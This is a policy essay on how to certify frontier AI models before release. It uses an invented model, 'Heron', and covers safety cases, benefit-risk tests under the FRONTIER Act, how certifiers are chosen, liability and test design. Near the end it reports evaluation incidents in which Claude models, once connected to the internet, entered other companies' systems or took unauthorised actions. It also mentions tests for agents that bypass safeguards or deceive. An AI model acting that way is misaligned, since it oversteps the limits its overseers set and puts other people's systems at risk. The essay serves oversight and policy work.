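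Engineers can't directly test whether a failure happens only once in a billion flight hours, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly that many. Instead, they measure how often the parts fail and use that to calculate the failure rate for the whole aircraft. If three independent systems can each control the aircraft, and each fails about once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

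The calculation is wrong if the systems are not independent. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, and more than 100 people died.

Aviation can find such mistakes because it keeps good records. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 analysis of the FRONTIER Act, puts commercial aviation's accident rate at about one fatal accident per 100 million flights, which is closer to the record of US airlines than to the worse worldwide record. Crew who promptly report a near miss usually escape punishment, so they have little reason to hide it, and investigators can demand evidence after a crash. The same analysis counts roughly 1,600 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures. As far as its author can tell, nobody with the power to ask follow-up questions has investigated any of them.

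A certifier could measure how often Heron's filter fails against today's attacks, but not against attacks that people invent next year. Adding another filter may not help much, because two filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. Attackers also look for Heron's weakest part, whereas wear on an aircraft's bolts is not deliberate. There have been no AI-assisted epidemics to check the predictions against.

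Even aviation regulators don't try to assign a failure rate to software. They require more careful development and testing where an error would be more dangerous. A one-in-a-billion rule for AI would therefore set a numerical limit that regulators don't set for aircraft software.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. For each platform, the operator must explain what could go wrong there and why its precautions are enough.

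Larkfield's safety case might claim that Heron, in the public app and with its present filter, adds almost nothing to the risk of a biological attack. To support this, Larkfield would have to show that:

- the filter stops most attempts;
- staff notice and ban people who keep trying;
- banned users can't easily come back;
- nobody can steal the weights and run Heron without the filter.

The flaw weakens the first of these claims, so Larkfield has to rely more on the second. Suppose it bans an account after five suspicious attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-fifty chance, an attacker gets through before the ban about 10% of the time. The chance rises to 18% with ten attempts and 64% with fifty. The certifier would then ask what happens when the attacker opens nine more accounts, which would allow fifty attempts in total. If Larkfield doesn't check identities, the ban achieves little and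 the argument fails.

The main strength of a safety case is that the standard can depend on where a system will be used, whereas a fixed score sets the same standard everywhere. A filter that fails one time in fifty might be acceptable in a hospital system, where Larkfield knows every user, but not in an app that anyone can join.

The main weakness is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to show that the system is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review later found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that AI audits could become "a checkbox exercise". Certifiers would need enough time and expertise to challenge the argument, and two good teams could still disagree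 about it.

A certifier can combine these methods. Capability limits can determine which dangers Larkfield has to address, and Larkfield can use a safety case to show how it addresses them. Minimum test scores for the safeguards would prevent Larkfield from passing with a well-written case and a terrible filter. The certifier should also have to estimate the remaining risk as a range, so that others can see where the certifier and Larkfield disagree. Even combined, these methods do not determine how much remaining risk is acceptable.

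### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for the licensed assessors who would review very large developers. The bill doesn't make release depend on meeting this test, but a certification law could.

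The bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
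- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawful activity of the federal government does not count, nor does a fall in share prices.

The comparison is lopsided because it counts all of Heron's benefits but only its catastrophic risks. If Heron's medical advice saves some people and causes others to take a dangerous dose, the calculation includes the people saved but not the overdoses, because overdoses that happen one at a time don't count as a catastrophe.

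The bill also leaves open how to measure a benefit. Suppose Heron's 20 million subscribers each get $200 a year more out of it than they pay, for a total of $4 billion. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so an economist could equate this benefit with about 300 lives. A certifier could then approve a model expected to kill 250 people a year because the time it saved subscribers was valued more highly than those lives.

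If Heron had ten times as many subscribers, the permitted risk would be ten times higher. Drug regulators also compare benefits and risks, but a patient who takes a drug usually gets both. Most people who died in an epidemic that Heron helped to start would have received no benefit from it.

### A hypothetical verdict

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an AI system called Heron saves 300 lives a year through better medical advice, and an epidemic started with its help would kill a million people. Two certifiers, Adler and Boyd, estimate the probability of such an epidemic.

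| | Adler | Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year to use Heron for this | 1 | 2 |
| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | Half | All |
| Share of those who succeed because of Heron | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Probability of an epidemic each year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lives saved a year | 300 | 300 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

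Adler and Boyd differ by a factor of only two or two and a half on each line of the estimate, but the differences multiply to a factor of ten. That puts their results on opposite sides of the break-even point, about 1 in 3,300, so they reach opposite verdicts. Both could be honest and competent. Adler thinks Larkfield will ban half the attackers before they get through, while Boyd thinks banned attackers will open new accounts. Neither has good data on how many people would try or how often an amateur with expert advice would succeed.

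They could also agree on the risk and disagree about the benefits. If hospitals and patients would otherwise use a competitor's model that saves 250 lives, Heron saves only 50 more and would fail even on Adler's estimate. The FRONTIER Act refers to "anticipated benefits" and doesn't specify whether to subtract benefits people could get elsewhere.

A legislature can't remove this uncertainty, but it can decide who bears it. Engineers often design a beam to carry several times the load they expect. Similarly, a law could require that a model's benefits outweigh its risk even if the risk is ten times the certifier's best estimate. Heron would then fail on Adler's estimate as well as Boyd's. If Larkfield fixed the filter and Adler's estimate fell to 1 in 100,000, Heron would pass, because the expected deaths after the tenfold margin would be 100, against 300 lives saved.

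Many people would still object if a regulator approved a model because it was expected to save more people than it killed. To address this objection, the law could set a limit on catastrophic risk that applies no matter how large the benefits are.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's June framework leaves benefits out. One of its options would let an agency act if a company's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards working. The risk must fall into one of four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

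This list is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's in most ways. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and thefts or assaults that a model commits without escaping control. But it adds automated research, which is important because a model that speeds up dangerous research can raise the risk long before any single incident.

The test is also stricter than the House bill's in one respect, because a popular product's benefits can't offset a significant risk. But Anthropic doesn't define "significant", so Adler might think that a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is below that level while Boyd disagrees. Under one of the framework's proposed safeguards against overreach, the agency couldn't act on its own view of the risk, so Larkfield could keep selling Heron if both its staff and the evaluator underestimated the risk.

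Anthropic's later draft bill set a higher threshold for government action. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

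Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since promised to change it. Whether harm is imminent is a poor test for certification, because before release nobody may know who will misuse a model or when.

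### How much of a standard exists

A certifier starting work in December 2026 would find plenty of guidance on procedure but very little on how safe a system must be to pass. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Larkfield could be certified under it and still sell Heron with the flaw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that year, which helps companies think about risks but sets no pass mark. The EU's technical standards for high-risk systems are late, and they wouldn't settle how much catastrophic risk is acceptable in a general-purpose model.

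CAISI is developing methods for evaluating advanced models, and the Foundation for American Innovation hopes government and industry will both use these methods. The White House accord's minimum standards will cover only companies' internal controls. Companies' own safety policies set the most specific limits on dangerous abilities, but the companies can rewrite them.

Any assessment can also provide only limited confidence at present. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Larkfield therefore could not meet a standard that required certainty about its honesty.

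### Who should write it

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the technical work to private assessors. Each assessor applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would decide whether these are adequate and write minimum requirements for assessments. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting verifiers compete to apply it. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

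Judging verifiers by their records works well when bad outcomes are common, because a careless verifier soon gets a bad record, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a verifier approves ten models that each carry a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster every year. On average, those models would cause one disaster a century, and the verifier's record could look excellent until then. Larkfield would also have an obvious reason to hire Adler if Adler and Boyd both had licences.

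Congress should decide how much catastrophic risk the public has to tolerate and whether benefits can justify more, because these choices are political and don't go out of date when algorithms improve. An agency should turn that decision into tests and minimum safeguards, and revise them at least once a year. Companies and assessors know the technology best, so they would propose methods, but they wouldn't have the final say. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits, in which a non-profit body sets the standards and the government gives final approval.

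### If the law comes first

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on company frameworks, on licensing assessors, and on which changes to a model or framework are large enough to matter. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists her other duties, which include reviewing incident reports and granting the licences. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the July bill appropriates no money for the work. The deadline therefore seems optimistic.

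A delay in licensing assessors has little immediate effect, because very large developers don't need an assessor until a year after the first one with spare capacity gets a licence. If none is licensed, the duty never begins. A certification law can't avoid the problem of delay in this way. If no standard exists when the law takes effect, either nobody can release a frontier model, which would be a moratorium that Congress may not have intended, or everybody can, which would make the law pointless until a standard was set.

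Newer proposals in Congress face the same problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to certification because it would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait". Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal safety standards.

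A certification law should include a temporary standard that applies from the first day. It could be as crude as a short list of dangerous abilities, a minimum performance for the filter, and a written safety case that government testers review. Some early decisions would be wrong, but the testers would learn which parts of the standard didn't work. An expiry date would push the agency to finish the permanent version.

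### Everyday harms

A standard for catastrophes is wrong for Heron's work in hospitals. Even if several of the patients whose urgency Heron underrates died every week, no single incident would come near 50 deaths, so the FRONTIER Act's test would not cover any of these deaths.

The sensible standard here is whether patients do better with Heron than with the care they would otherwise get. Requiring zero errors would be too strict, because nurses make mistakes too. Suppose nurses working without Heron underrate three patients in a thousand, and Heron underrates one. Across the 40 hospitals that is twelve people a day instead of four, so Heron prevents eight of these mistakes a day, and a hospital that refused to use it would do more harm.

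Hospitals can measure the rate of serious mistakes, unlike the probability of an epidemic. The group sees about 360,000 emergency patients in three months. If half the hospitals used Heron, the certifier would expect about 180 serious mistakes in those hospitals and 540 in the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The certifier could also check whether Heron did well overall but badly with some patients, such as those who speak little English. It could then require an interpreter or refuse approval for those patients.

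Weighing benefits against risks makes much more sense in this setting. The same patients face the risks and get the benefits, there are enough cases to measure both, and a hospital can switch Heron off if results get worse. Other sensitive uses need their own comparisons. A bank's lending model should make fewer unjustified refusals than its loan officers do, and an exam-monitoring system should falsely accuse fewer students than a human invigilator does. Good results in these uses should not excuse the hole in the biological-weapons filter.

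## Choosing and licensing the certifiers

Adler would approve Heron and Boyd would refuse it, so the choice of certifier can decide the outcome. A certification law has to specify who employs the certifiers, who picks one for each model, who pays them, and who checks their work.

Legislators can choose among four main designs. A government agency can test models itself. A government can license private assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would. AI companies can fund a single standards body that federal officials oversee. Or a government can designate outside organisations to issue certificates to the companies that hire them, as EU countries do with notified bodies.

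| | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Who pays | Who can punish bad work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester | Has classified knowledge of weapons, but cannot match industry pay | Does not need the companies' business, but politicians can interfere | Slow if short of staff | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | Congress and the courts |
| Licensed assessors | Can hire specialists at market rates | Weak if developers choose them | Fast, because they compete for clients | The developer | The agency that licenses them |
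| Industry-funded body | Can hire specialists and buy computing power | Depends on its board and a handful of funders | Fast if well funded, but developers have no alternative if it is slow | The industry | The federal overseer |
| Notified bodies | Experienced with products and paperwork, less so with frontier models | Weak, because manufacturers choose them | Often slow for medical devices | The developer | The national authority and the courts |

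### A government tester

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants an AI agency modelled on the FAA. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. Such an agency could deny Heron certification without losing a client. It could also test Heron against classified information about biological weapons, which most private assessors may not see.

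CAISI's recent history shows how vulnerable a government tester can be. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned a few months later, and the centre still has no permanent leader. It also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

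In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

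The risk of political interference would be greater if CAISI issued certificates, because a president could then get a friendly company's unsafe model certified or keep a critic's safe model off the market. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the director a fixed term, funding the agency through compulsory fees, and requiring it to publish its reasons for every decision. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House panel approved a bill in June that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but a certifier would also need its individual decisions protected from political interference.

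### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a proposal that begins with voluntary reviews and ends with certification. It calls for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

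The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had released the weights. Models below the thresholds, including those of most startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage frontier developers to publish technical details in model cards, protect their systems from hackers, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

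At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other fields, with help from federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. It could also check whether AI agents tried to bypass their safeguards or showed signs of deception. Hassabis also wants the tests to encourage practices such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping models' reasoning readable to people.

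Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. Developers would also work with the body to fix critical flaws discovered after release. If the dangers grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The body might revise its tests every three months at first. It would write the early ones in consultation with the developers, then build the expertise to create its own secret tests, which companies could not train their models to pass. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. The body could also use outside auditors. Hassabis hopes its work would lead to shared international standards.

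Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, wanted his proposed AI watchdog running within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the proposal's supporters. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was already reviewing a plan based on FINRA.

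The proposal's main attraction is that the body could afford to hire the people it needs. Ordinary US civil-service salaries top out just below $200,000, and AI companies pay good researchers several times that. But Hassabis does not specify who would decide when the tests were ready to become mandatory. If that were left to a board that depended on the developers' money, the voluntary stage could last for years. Congress could set a date for the tests to become mandatory and let the SEC's equivalent postpone it only if it published its reasons.

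FINRA's funding model would also be riskier in AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can displease a typical member without risking much of its budget. If six companies shared the cost of an AI standards body equally, any one of them could cut the body's budget by a sixth by refusing to pay. Payments should therefore be compulsory and set by a formula that the developers do not control.

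A private body with the power to keep Heron off the market would also face a legal problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed its decision. A federal agency might similarly need to review a standards body's refusals, and it would have to do so quickly if the whole assessment was supposed to take 30 days.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

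The FRONTIER Act calls its licensed private assessors independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the House of Representatives text, an applicant for a licence would file a plan with the Under Secretary for AI Security. The plan would set out the applicant's proposed tests and explain how it would prescribe fixes, check that developers made them, and keep its methods up to date. It would also name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people who would do the assessments.

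The Under Secretary could grant a licence only if she found that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. Expert panels on particular risks could advise her. Independence is hard to demonstrate when AI companies pay the assessor's fees, and the bill leaves most of the details to regulations. The regulations would have to cover conflicts of interest, reporting on sources of funding, and checks on the assessor's staff and leaders. It would also be useful for them to limit how much of an assessor's income came from one developer and bar its staff from owning shares in the companies they examine.

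The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if she found that:

- the assessor's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the assessor had departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change had compromised its independence;
- models it had verified did not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

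An assessor could keep its licence even if models it had assessed turned out to be too dangerous, provided that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer's failure to make them was the cause. This gives assessors a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list dozens of possible problems in every report so that they can later point to the one that mattered.

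Fathom supports competing assessors partly because the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved inadequate. That threat is credible only if there are many other assessors. If three assessors served the whole industry, revoking one licence would leave some developers without an assessor, and the Under Secretary might be reluctant to do it. Accounting had this problem after Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002 and left four large firms.

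The bill has more specific rules for the separate yearly compliance audits. A developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. It could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted some auditing provisions clarified, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

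Even an independent auditor needs records to examine. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late if no records were made at the time of the decisions. If an assessor arrived in December to find out why Larkfield had released Heron in June, employees might have forgotten their doubts or left the company. A certification law could require Larkfield to record each important safety decision, along with any objections, on the day of the decision.

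### When the company picks its examiner

Under the July text, a very large developer would choose its own IVO. A ban on payments that depend on the result would not stop Larkfield from hiring a different IVO the following year. The IVO would know this when deciding how to describe the hole in Heron's filter.

Letting a developer choose its assessor can also distort the result even when every assessor is honest. Suppose 70% of assessors would refuse Heron. If the government assigned one at random, Heron would have a 30% chance of passing. If Larkfield could try five assessors whose judgments were independent, the chance that at least one approved would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Real assessors would often agree, so the advantage would be smaller, but it could still be large.

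A register of applications would make this harder, because each new certifier would see that others had refused. Larkfield could still study the certifiers' past decisions and apply to the most lenient one first. To prevent that, someone other than Larkfield has to choose the certifier.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, and those in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors.

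For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams went back to a random selection of factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

The auditors whom factories had chosen reported that 7% of control factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but according to independent measurements, 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

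Some auditors worked for both groups of factories at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not choosing and paying them. This suggests that the arrangements mattered more than individual auditors' honesty. However, the trial introduced random assignment, the payment changes and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

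Factory emissions are also easier to remeasure than AI systems are to reassess. Two teams that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, while Adler and Boyd could disagree about Heron for good reasons. But some parts of an AI assessment are easy to repeat. If an assessor reported that Heron's filter failed once in 5,000 attempts when the true rate was one in 50, a second team could soon discover the error.

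Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators. Her 19 November announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, included a summary and promised the full text later. The method of assignment will matter, because an official who picked evaluators by hand could send a tough one to a company the president disliked and an easy one to the president's friends.

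A lottery among assessors qualified to examine the relevant risks would be safer. Larkfield could object if the assessor had a specific conflict, such as an employee who had recently worked for a competitor, but could not reject one for being strict. The government should also collect the fee and pay the assessor, as the researchers did in Gujarat. With only three assessors, each would know it would soon assess Larkfield again, so a government team would still need to run repeat tests.

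### Immunity from lawsuits

If a model caused a catastrophe, the July bill would protect a licensed IVO that had assessed it from almost every lawsuit over the losses. The one exception covers death or serious physical injury. Victims would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. The House of Representatives text takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other products for public health emergencies. That definition requires an intention to achieve a wrongful purpose, so carelessness would not be enough.

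An assessor that followed the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Victims could not demand its internal documents until the assessor had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the assessor even for deliberate fraud, because the exception covers only physical harm to people.

Without some protection from liability, though, many capable firms would refuse the work. Suppose an assessor earned $5 million a year from Larkfield and faced a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a court would order it to pay $10 billion. Its expected loss would be $10 million a year, twice its fee, so a large accounting firm would be foolish to accept.

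A small firm with $20 million in assets might accept, because bankruptcy would cap its loss at that amount. Its expected loss would then be only $20,000 a year, so it would have little financial reason to spend another $1 million on better tests, even if they would halve the risk. Unlimited liability could therefore fill the market with firms that are too small to cover the damages, without making them much more careful.

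The bill's solution lets larger firms in but gives up more than it needs to. It would be better to make assessors liable for gross negligence up to a fixed amount and require them to carry insurance for it. At the same odds, a $100 million limit would make the expected cost $100,000 a year, or 2% of the fee. Insurers would have a reason to inspect assessors' methods and charge careless firms more. The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability.

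Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, so the government might have to provide the cover for the first few years. Repeat tests would still do more than lawsuits to keep assessors careful, because they can expose bad work before anyone gets hurt.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

An agency that lacks staff may delegate part of its job to the company's own experts. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays their salaries.

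Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but important safety documents still described the weaker version. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

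A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

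The FAA could not easily have taken all the work back. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that this would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. AI certifiers will also be tempted to delegate, because Larkfield's engineers understand Heron better than anyone else does.

Larkfield's staff can run tests and supply data, but they should not make findings for the certifier. The certifier should examine any new or critical safeguard itself, and Larkfield should have to report every important change made during the assessment. Congress moved in this direction in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf and restricted delegation on new safety-critical features.

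### The notified body behind the PIP implants

An outside certifier can fail even when it employs none of the manufacturer's staff. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to be the notified body for its breast implants. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

TÜV announced its inspections in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. The inspectors concentrated on the company's documents and quality system and did not test the implants. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 or more women had received PIP implants.

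In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. EU rules for medical devices now require notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years, and to test samples.

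AI certifiers should likewise check the product that customers get. Larkfield could submit Heron with a strict filter, then loosen it a month later because subscribers complained about refusals. The certifier could open an ordinary account under another name and repeat some of its attacks. It should also be able to inspect Larkfield's servers without notice, because the company might recognise the account and give it special treatment.

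The stricter device rules caused a shortage of certifiers. When they took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under them. Manufacturers could not get certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

### Are there enough certifiers?

AI has even fewer organisations that could start work soon. CAISI has tested many frontier models, but on a small budget. The British AI Security Institute is better funded and has more than 100 technical staff. It could share methods with an American certifier, but Congress is very unlikely to let a foreign government decide what US companies may release.

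METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that evaluate frontier models, have relevant experience but employ only dozens of people. METR relies on donations and does not charge developers for evaluations, so it would have to change how it works if developers paid assessors directly. Accounting firms and companies like TÜV have thousands of auditors, but few of them could find a new way past Heron's biology filter. The national laboratories have weapons experts, but they already have other jobs.

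The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessments would not need a large workforce. If seven companies met the definition of a very large developer and each needed two reports a year, there would be 14 reports a year. Certifying every new model would take far more people. Epoch AI projects about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 200 by 2030, which implies about 57 new ones a year. If each also had two later versions that needed certificates, there would be about 170 assessments a year.

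If each assessment took ten specialists six weeks, or 60 person-weeks, 170 assessments a year would require 10,200 person-weeks. That is the work of 255 people if each spends 40 weeks a year on assessments. Repeating a fifth of the assessments would raise the number to about 306. At $500,000 per person for pay, computing and other costs, the system would cost $153 million a year, or about $900,000 per assessment. Fifteen specialists could complete each assessment in four weeks, within Hassabis's 30 days.

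Large AI companies could easily afford certification. Certifiers would have more trouble finding specialists, because the same companies want to hire them. Former employees of an AI company such as Larkfield would make excellent assessors, but they might still own its shares or hope to return. A certifier could require them to sell the shares and bar them from assessing Larkfield's models for two years.

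The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence. The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law. That information would need to be available before a certification law's deadlines took effect, or the law could repeat the EU's experience with medical devices.

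It could also start with less work. If only the twelve most capable new models needed certificates in the first year, the work would require about 22 specialists and $10.8 million under the same assumptions, including repeat assessments. That is slightly more than CAISI's total budget of $10 million, so even this smaller programme would need new money.

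## Testing a system and what the tests can show

If a lottery assigns Heron to Boyd, fifteen specialists have four weeks to decide whether Larkfield may release it. They have to determine exactly what they are testing, find out what Heron can do without its safeguards, try to get past the safeguards, and examine Larkfield itself. Then they have to write a finding limited to what four weeks of testing can support.

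### Fixing the version and agreeing access

Developers keep adjusting a model until its release, and often afterwards, so Boyd starts by recording the version: the weights, the standing instructions, the filters and their settings, the tools Heron can use, and how long it may reason before it answers. A hash, a short code computed from the weights file, changes if anyone alters even one number in the file.

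Two versions of the same model can perform quite differently. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute thought the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

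Ten attempts are too few to show how much better the newer version was. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to get through a simulated industrial control system, so the improvement was probably real. A certificate based on the older version would have understated what the newer one could do.

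Boyd and Larkfield next agree on what the team may see. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers. Gray-box access includes some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes all of them. Boyd also needs Heron's written reasoning, Larkfield's own test results, enough computing power for long experiments, and a copy of Heron without its filters. For documents too sensitive to share widely, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few team members read them on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

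A certification law should guarantee this access. If Larkfield could negotiate over the access, it would have a reason to withhold whatever might embarrass it.

### Testing with the safeguards off

The first tests use Heron without its filter. Some people will get past the filter and others may steal the weights, so Boyd needs to know what they would gain. The results also affect how good the filter has to be, since a filter that people can sometimes get past hardly matters if the model can provide little information about pathogens.

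Biology specialists can ask Heron to plan an experiment, find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, or coach science graduates through harmless tasks that need similar skills to dangerous ones. Security specialists can give it a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. Both groups try to get Heron's best performance by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and many attempts. METR found that only seven of twelve company safety policies committed to testing a model's full capabilities in this way, so a certifier can't assume that the developer has already done it.

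These tests can themselves be dangerous. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, an evaluation partner misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, and Claude models then entered other companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

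Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, at the AI Security Institute. Testers had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. Boyd's team should check the isolation of its test network before every run and have someone ready to stop the run if the model escapes. If a law required about 170 assessments a year, each using a version of a frontier model without safeguards, even a small chance of escape in each assessment would add up.

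### Zero Energy

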